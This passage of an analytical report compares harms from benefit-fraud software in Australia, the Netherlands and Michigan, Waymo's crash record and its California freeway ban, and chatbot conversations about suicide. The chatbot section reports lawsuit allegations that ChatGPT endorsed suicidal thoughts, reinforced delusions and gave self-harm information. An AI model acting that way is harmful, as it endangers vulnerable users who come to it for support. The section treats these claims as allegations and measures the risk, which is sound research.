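The state's auditor general published an audit of MiDAS in April 2016, about a year after reporters began covering the false accusations. The auditors found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. The system was usually wrong, and people cannot rebut an accusation they do not understand. The agency did not say until the autumn of 2015 that employees would start to double-check the system's findings.

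### What the software did and what the agencies added

| | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the software | Spread income over fortnights and calculate a debt | Choose applications for review | Find mismatches and judge whether they were fraud |
| Typical error | Uneven earnings looked like undeclared income | Foreign nationality raised the risk score | Mistakes and misunderstandings counted as fraud |
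| Human decision before the harm | Often none | A review by an official | Often none |
| What law or administration added | People had to disprove debts with old records | Small faults could cost a whole year's benefit | Large fines on top of repayment |

In all three places, the agency treated its suspicion as correct until the person proved otherwise. An innocent person who did not reply because they had moved house or were too ill to open the post was therefore treated like someone who had no defence. If the agencies had relied on their own evidence, they would have had to drop many of these cases, because the annual totals and mismatched records did not show what the person had done.

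The agencies could also start collecting a debt before any independent review of the case. By the time an appeal cancels the debt a year later, the person may already have lost their home. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that Australia's benefit agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering such debts, as for other debtors. With that limit, fewer people would have to find payslips from many years earlier.

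The hospital case helps show how much these powers matter. If 93% of MiDAS's automated findings were wrong, 7% were right, and the share of correct alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was little higher at four health systems. A nurse could usually dismiss the sepsis model's false alarms within minutes, but a false alarm in Michigan was already an official finding with a fine attached.

State law set the fine, which could be up to four times the overpayment when MiDAS began operating. A person falsely accused of taking $5,000 could therefore owe $25,000 in total. Michigan later reduced the penalties. Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* gives the fine for a first case as 100% of the overpayment, so the same person would owe $10,000. The change in the law cut the financial harm from each false finding by 60% without any change to the software.

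### Compensation up to 2026

| | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 400,000 | 43,753 parents recognised as victims | About 40,000 |
| Main compensation | A$475 million for about 125,000 people | More than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | $20 million |
| Average payment | A$3,800 | About €40,400 | $500 if all 40,000 had shared equally |

The averages are a poor guide to how much each group suffered. The table leaves out the debts the Australian government refunded or cancelled, which seem to have been most of its costs. The Dutch figure depends on a political decision to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000. Michigan's payment comes from a 2022 class-action settlement, and only some of the people affected were entitled to a share.

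Australia had agreed to pay A$112 million in an earlier settlement, before the royal commission uncovered what officials had known. In June 2026 a federal judge approved another A$548.5 million, including the A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September parliament passed a law exempting the new payments from income tests (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). Without it, the payments might have reduced some people's benefits.

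Under the Dutch government's formula, described in Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), parents receive 25% of the amount they wrongly lost as compensation for material damage, plus €500 for every half-year that the problems lasted. Those whose total is below €30,000 receive €30,000. Parents can apply separately for further losses.

The number of victims is uncertain. Of 69,577 people who applied, the Dutch government recognised 43,753 as victims. People involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of these may not have been victims (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). If they are right, the true number could be below 24,000. But 14,805 parents who failed a quick first test turned out to be victims when officials looked more closely.

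The government faced the same tradeoff as someone setting an alert threshold. A strict test would have rejected more real victims, while a generous one paid more people who had suffered no injustice. After years of wrongly treating parents as fraudsters, ministers had good reason to prefer the generous test. But internal emails and memos that NRC saw suggest that the extra cases delayed help for people the office really had wronged.

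In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government says that judges had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and that the agency missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, four times the amount paid in the main compensation, partly because it also includes debt relief and practical support for families.

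The government hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Palmen warned parliament that the government would miss this target unless the work sped up. One foundation that handles claims for further losses was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

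More people may also have a claim. In November 2026 the court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of the mother whose debts had snowballed. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not cover every child of a victim. The judgment is interim, and the court has yet to decide what damage the children suffered (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*).

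### Is Amsterdam's Smart Check a negative case?

These three failures should be compared with a negative case, one where similar harm did not occur. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a tempting candidate because the city knew about the childcare benefits affair and tried to do better.

Smart Check estimated which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and learned from past cases. An employee then checked the applications it flagged, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national register of algorithms. The city began the project in 2021 and spent a lot of time and money on testing.

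The first tests showed bias, so the city revised the model and tried it on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) ask whether such a program can ever be fair. They report in MIT Technology Review that the city concluded the pilot had been neither fair nor effective.

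Part of the harm of the childcare benefits affair could also have occurred in the Smart Check pilot. The model learned from earlier investigations, so if officials had unfairly suspected some groups, it could repeat the pattern. People who apply for social assistance usually have little money, and an unjustified investigation could delay a payment they need for food. The pilot therefore meets Mahoney and Goertz's test for the harm of discriminatory selection.

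Smart Check probably offers little evidence about what prevents the large false debts that ruined families, because it only screened new applications, before the city had paid anything. A wrong decision at that point might leave someone without income, but it could not create a debt for years of past benefits.

If Amsterdam's model was biased against women in live use, some women probably faced checks that similar men avoided. The case shows more clearly that measuring a small pilot can expose a problem before it affects a whole city. The Dutch benefits office, by contrast, used its model for more than six years.

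A better comparison would be an agency that matches income records for people it has already paid, can reclaim the money, and has made few serious mistakes. Such agencies may well exist, but they have little reason to publish a study when little has gone wrong.

### Would the harm have happened without the software?

People describe these affairs in ways that suggest different culprits. The Australian name, "Robodebt", implies that a machine was to blame, while the Dutch usually call their case the benefits scandal. In Michigan, news reports attributed false accusations to the computer system.

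The royal commission mostly blamed people. It called Robodebt a "costly failure of public administration" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Of its 57 recommendations, two deal directly with automated decisions and 13 with government lawyers and legal advice. This balance partly reflects what an inquiry can hope to fix, but it also fits the facts. Staff had made the same averaging error by hand in some cases before 2015, though on a much smaller scale.

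That smaller scale is the best argument on the other side. Checking hundreds of thousands of mismatches by hand would have required many staff, and some of them would surely have noticed that people were submitting payslips that contradicted the averages. Automation made each debt so cheap to raise that the agency did not need to ask whether it was worth pursuing. In the simple model of harm, the policy caused the error and determined its severity, while the software greatly increased the number of uses.

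The Dutch benefits office reclaimed money from the mother in the Hague case in 2007 and 2011. If those dates refer to when it took the money, and not to the years the benefits covered, it did so before the risk model existed. In another well-known group of cases, investigators stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Neither action required a risk score, so it seems likely that the recovery rules would have ruined some families without any algorithm, and that the model mainly affected which families faced the rules.

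The discrimination, however, came from the model itself. Two families with identical paperwork could have different chances of a review because one was not Dutch. Gentler recovery rules would have reduced the damage but left that injustice in place. The most useful missing figure is the share of recognised victims whom the model had selected. If that share is small, the model accounts for little of the total harm. If it is large, researchers would still need to know how many of those families staff would have picked anyway.

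The case against the software is strongest in Michigan, because MiDAS both found the mismatch and made the accusation. But someone decided to let it issue findings on its own, and its error rate differed greatly from that of the other cases, which suggests this decision mattered a lot.

MiDAS also stayed in use after the scandal, which allows a rough comparison of the same system under different management. During the pandemic, the agency removed some of its fraud controls, according to Bridge Michigan. A later state audit found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. The auditors blamed incorrect programming, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. The system had earlier fined innocent people, and it was now undercharging people whom the agency had found to have committed fraud. Because the programming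 and the policy had both changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects, but it does show that knowing which system an agency uses is of little help in predicting the harm.

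## Driverless taxis on city streets and freeways

A driverless taxi company usually has to state in advance where and in what conditions its cars will drive, and California requires it to get approval. The company also knows how many miles its cars have covered. This makes taxis the easiest of the five cases to measure, and Waymo, the largest American operator, has very good figures. California nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

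### Where the cars may drive

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the company designed it to operate, such as the area, the types of road, the speed limit and the weather. Driverless taxis have Level 4 automation, which means that the software does all the driving within this domain and nobody has to be ready to take over. The car should not drive itself outside the domain.

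Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. For years its passengers travelled only on surface streets, not freeways. In November 2025 it began offering freeway rides in a few areas, and a passenger could then ride 45 miles from San Francisco's city hall to San Jose's airport, according to the news site Police1. The same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with another state regulator.

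The domain formally records the setting, which is one part of the deployment context. It describes general conditions, but roads change by the hour. A road crew may close a freeway lane at ten at night, and the car then has to interpret the cones. California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials send companies a temporary "do not enter" zone, which any car already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. Because these zones are for public safety issues, they may not help with routine roadworks.

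### Compulsory crash reports

Since 2021, the Standing General Order issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first the order covered any amount of property damage, so a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash.

The current reporting terms took effect on 16 June 2025, and Waymo (2025) describes them in notes to its safety data. A company must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. If nobody was hurt, it must report a crash that caused more than $1,000 in damage. It must also report a crash with less damage if no other vehicle was involved or if its own car hit the other vehicle.

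These terms help a regulator look for defects, but they make counts of minor crashes almost useless for comparison. A fleet whose cars other drivers often bumped lightly would have appeared to improve in June 2025 even if its driving had not changed. Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones for this reason.

The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and other companies do not.

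### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of serious injury crashes was 95% lower. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately.

Waymo's own researchers did the analysis. They estimated the human crash rate in the counties where the cars operate by dividing police-reported crashes, taken from state records, by the miles people drove there. They counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense city areas have more crashes per mile.

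About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers also raised their estimate of the human crash rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of these drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

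The researchers could not match everything, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, partly addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars.

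The main comparison also ignores the time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. Overnight miles make up about four times as large a share of Waymo's driving as of human driving, and human crash rates are much higher overnight. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reproduces the company's account of a study that matched time and place over 127 million miles. In that study, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and more than half of the difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

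The results by city help to separate the software from its surroundings.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is only about 65% above its lowest. Waymo's percentage improvement over human drivers therefore depends more on how often people crash in each city than on how well the software drives there. For example, Waymo crashes less often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but its improvement looks much larger in San Francisco.

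The reduction in crashes also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of the federal reports, found that in serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Better software can do only so much to keep a car from being hit by an inattentive driver behind it.

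### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison using reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads. They then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736.

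Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, and injury crashes were 81% rarer, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The injury result is very close to Waymo's own. This is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient method, but weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate, since both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage from the company.

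The two analyses differ more on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS studied an earlier period and included crashes that only damaged property. Waymo also notes that California's police records systematically miss such crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

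Another problem is that driverless taxis often have no passengers who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so the lack of passengers explains about 42% of the gap between the two injury rates.

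Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This makes it hard to attribute most of the safety benefit to empty seats. However, if a taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its crash rate per passenger mile is double its rate per mile. Even then, at 18% of the human rate per mile, the service would have to drive more than five times as many miles as human drivers for the same trips before it caused more injury crashes.

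Older research suggests that automated vehicles may do badly in particular conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), compares 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human drivers at dawn or dusk and about twice as frequent when turning. The paper's data include cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones, so these figures are a poor guide to today's taxis. In Jang's own data, crashes in which a turning vehicle cuts across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones.

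### Closed freeways and police traffic control

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Freeways are safer for human drivers. According to Awan, the fatal crash rate across 50 American urban areas is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Roadworks on freeways have proved difficult for driving software, though freeways might otherwise be expected to be easier for it too, since they have no crossings and few pedestrians.

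In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who described a car that "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). The recall was a software update that changed how the cars recognise construction zones and choose routes. Freeway rides resumed in late July.

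On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after more of them entered active work zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back every lane. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety".

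The order covered only California and still allowed Waymo to use surface streets. But the company stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The rides were still suspended on 20 November, when Anderson wrote *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (2026), and no news of a restart had appeared by early December.

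Fortune reported in November 2026, in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans", that Waymo says no collisions resulted from the incidents behind the ban. The regulator therefore acted on a hazard before anyone had been hurt. The possible harm was severe, because stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous and the people in a closed lane are workers on foot. On a city street, a car whose software can't handle a situation can often stop without much danger. A Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker, but no human approves each manoeuvre beforehand.

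Other recalls point to a similar weakness on ordinary streets. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because they had driven past stopped school buses. By 30 November 2026 it had issued two more recalls on a single day, one without a fix yet, according to Carscoops' "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day". A chain across a driveway, a bus with its stop sign out and a line of cones all close a route that is normally open. These changes may be especially hard for software that has learned where cars usually go.

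However, recalls are weak evidence that the cars are worse than people in these situations. A human driver who illegally passes a school bus may be fined, but the violation doesn't lead to a recall affecting other drivers. Nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so there is no human benchmark for the failure that led to the ban.

### How an average can hide a dangerous setting

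A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall but much more dangerous in one setting. In this invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles, 1% of them through road closures and police stops. Human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles everywhere. The driverless cars have 0.15 times that rate on ordinary miles and three times that rate at closures and police stops.

| | Ordinary miles | Closures and police stops | All miles |
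|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 99 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| Injury crashes with human drivers | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| Injury crashes with driverless cars | 59.4 | 12 | 71.4 |
| Difference | −85% | +200% | −82% |

The difficult setting accounts for 1% of the fleet's miles and 17% of its crashes, but it barely affects the average. If human drivers took over only those miles, the total would fall from about 71 crashes to 63. Banning the cars from that setting but allowing them elsewhere would therefore prevent the most crashes. Someone could consistently praise the fleet's record and support the ban.

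The average also depends on where the company expands. If closures and police stops made up 10% of miles, the reduction would shrink from 82% to 56.5% with the same software.

Such a problem is hard to detect when the harm is rare. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious injury crashes per million miles, which is close to Waymo's benchmark, and the driverless cars again have three times as many in the difficult setting. Over a million miles there, they would average 0.6 serious injury crashes and have a 55% chance of having none, so a company that waited for serious injuries would probably see nothing wrong.

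The comparison behind Waymo's 82% figure excludes freeways, so the figure is no evidence of how safe the cars are there. To show that, Waymo would need to publish freeway crashes and miles separately, and preferably report how many closures its cars met and how many they entered.

### Cruise's incomplete account

Regulators get most of their information about a crash from the company involved. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

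Pulling over is usually sensible because it clears the road for other traffic. Here it made a crash that another driver had started much worse. Anyone deciding whether Cruise's cars could stay on the road needed to know that the car had dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

The DMV said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by the company later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

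The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In the three weeks before that, other Cruise taxis had kept driving with the same flaw, and the company later recalled 950 vehicles to correct it. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its first reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month. A California State Assembly document lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

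Companies still write the descriptions in the federal reports. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the separate fields in which companies record facts such as the point of contact. Those fields showed the automated car striking the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. When an airbag deployed, at least 18% of the descriptions didn't mention it. The companies did disclose these facts in the fields, but someone who read only the descriptions would get too favourable a picture.

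### What miles and crash counts leave out

Even with these gaps, the taxi data are much better for comparison than those from the other sectors. Researchers can compare the taxis with human drivers on the same streets, using miles driven as a common measure of exposure, and companies have to report crashes. British police do not always record their face searches, and exposure to chatbots can only be roughly estimated. In the benefits cases, nobody knows how many false debts officials would have raised without the software.

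But the advantage is largely limited to one company. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another taxi company, but could not calculate crash rates because it lacked mileage data. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to rare situations. A car that drives 10,000 miles may encounter dozens of stopped school buses or none, depending on the hour and the neighbourhood. Failures per stopped bus encountered would be a fairer measure than failures per mile, and Waymo could probably calculate it from its cars' sensor records. Researchers would need something like cameras on the buses to calculate the same rate for human drivers.

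A crash count also gives the same weight to different events. The Cruise crash would have counted as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged the pedestrian. Waymo's measure of serious injuries captures some of this difference, but it also excludes harm that occurs without a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. If a patient had died because of the delay, Waymo's injury crash rate would not have changed.

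## Chatbots and users at risk of self-harm

A chatbot company can store every conversation, but it seldom finds out what a user did afterwards, whereas taxi companies learn of nearly every crash their cars are in. The chatbot company also knows little about who is typing. Students revising for exams and people thinking about suicide both use OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the main way to tell them apart is by what they write.

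ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. With that many users, even a very rare kind of conversation happens many thousands of times a day.

### What families and states allege

In early 2026 a California judge coordinated lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of causing psychological harm and, in some cases, suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves. Coordination lets one court in San Francisco handle the evidence and legal questions the cases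 share, and does not imply that the judge has accepted any of the claims.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the cases using the motion for coordination, which it describes as a partisan account. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The lawsuits are about GPT-4o, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. OpenAI replaced that model as ChatGPT's default in August 2025.

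More lawsuits followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon. In November Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a similar claim against Google involving its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl.

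Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state might therefore win largely because of what the company told its customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

OpenAI replied that it had already built in protections for children. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten of them use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures provide little information about the teenagers most at risk. If one in 100 spent five hours a day and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just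 under 15 minutes.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented personas, agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers' mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement ends a claim without a court deciding whether it was true. By October, Character.AI was bankrupt, after those lawsuits and serious revenue problems (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

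The San Francisco cases were still under way on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared, so their claims about individual deaths remain allegations. Chat logs give these cases an unusually full record for process tracing, because they contain exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, but they don't establish what the person would have done without it. People who confide in a chatbot about suicide are often already in danger. Plaintiffs also quote the passages that help their case.

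### How many users are at risk

The most useful figures come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Of 850 million users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking appear in 0.05% of messages. Neither figure accounts for people who are in danger but write nothing that suggests it.

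Finding these users is a base-rate problem, which OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Out of a million weekly users, about 1,500 would be at risk. A hypothetical detector that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only 12% of its alerts would be right. If an alert only adds a helpline number to the answer, false alarms do little harm and a low threshold makes sense. The same detector would be much more dangerous if every alert sent police to the user's home.

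False alarms also make the problem hard to measure. Counting that detector's alerts would put 1.1% of users at risk, seven times the true share. OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The company also measured how well ChatGPT responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm. It had updated its GPT-5 model that month and compared the new version with earlier ones in three ways.

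| What OpenAI compared | Who or what judged the responses | Result for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, before and after the changes | OpenAI's own estimate | 65% fewer poor responses |
| 630 responses to difficult conversations, against GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 52% fewer poor responses |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, against the August version of GPT-5 | Automated grading | 91% acceptable, up from 77% |

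The new version did better in all three comparisons, but OpenAI ran them and had a stake in the result. In its tests of sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a different clinician would have accepted some of the responses rated "poor".

### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues used these figures to work out whether the problem was growing. They began with the incident databases, which show a steep rise.

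| Records that match | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Of the other six matches in the AI Incident Database for 2025, three were safety tests and three were general accounts of the problem. One of the general accounts covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A language model estimated the harm in each record, and its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of that came from the OpenAI record and one about chatbot personas that promote self-harm. The recorded harm was thousands of conversations higher partly because OpenAI published its figures, and a company that published none would not have added to the total.

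Even the cleaned counts say little about risk, because far more people used chatbots in 2025 and few harms pass all six filters on the way to a database. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask a question that names both the harm and the opportunity for it. They build it from four parts, whose initials spell SORT:

- Subject: conversations between chatbots and users in the United States
- Opportunity: the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
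- Risk event: the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them
- Timeframe: one calendar year

Exposure is the number of conversations that fit the first two parts, and harm is the number that also fit the third. The wording matters because a question about teenagers who died would match very few records, while one about any upsetting answer would match too many to interpret.

The researchers then grade the evidence for each number. Tier 1 is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources. At Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the estimate falls to Tier 4 and the researchers give no figure. Confidence in the overall result cannot exceed confidence in the weaker of the two numbers.

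Finally, they compare two periods and place the trend in one of four categories.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, but need watching | Escalating: needs an urgent response |
| Exposure falling | Receding: neither is getting worse | Concentrating: fewer people at risk, but each at greater risk |

A trend that is too uncertain to place is "unclassifiable". Even when a trend is "mitigating", total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls.

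### From 4 million conversations to 12 million

No company publishes the number of American conversations about suicide, so Mengesha and colleagues made a Tier 2 estimate. For December 2025, they started with ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users, about 18% of whom, or 153 million, are in the United States. ChatGPT had a little over 60% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so they scaled this up to 243 million weekly American users across all of them. If 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicide, there were about 365,000 such conversations a week. The same method gives 34 million users and 51,000 conversations a week for January 2024. Adding up the months gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

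The researchers then estimated how many of these went badly. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of responses were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October. The table splits 2025 into these periods, on the assumption that the number of users grew evenly through the year from about 75 million.

| Period | Conversations about suicide or self-harm | Share with poor responses | Poor responses |
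|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025, as published | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, which is a mitigating factor, but the number of poor responses rose by two-thirds because there were three times as many conversations.

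The split also suggests that harm had dropped sharply by the end of 2025, although the yearly totals alone make it look as if harm was still growing. On these assumptions, chatbots gave about 650,000 poor responses in July 2025 but only about 126,000 in December. The December figure is slightly lower than the 133,000 in January 2024, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

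### How certain is the trend?

Each of the four totals is uncertain, so the researchers ran a simulation. They judged that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. For example, the true number of poor responses in 2024 would probably lie between 1.2 million and 4.8 million. The simulation repeatedly drew a random value for each total from its range and classified the resulting trend. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

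By the published formulas, the failure rate fell in about 82% of draws, rose in 14% and barely changed in 4%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, as a penalty for disagreement about the direction, and divides the remaining 68% between mitigating and escalating. The other 31.6% goes to unclassifiable, so this figure is much larger than the share of draws without a clear trend. This reports the result cautiously, but the weights still depend on the factors of two and 1.5, which are rough judgements.

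The same method gives a firmer answer for driverless cars. Reported incidents in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, largely because the researchers assumed the compulsory crash reports were accurate to within 10%. That assumption may be too generous, because the reporting rules changed in June 2025. The method could not classify wrongful arrests after face recognition because the researchers had no total for police searches.

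### Where the estimate could be wrong

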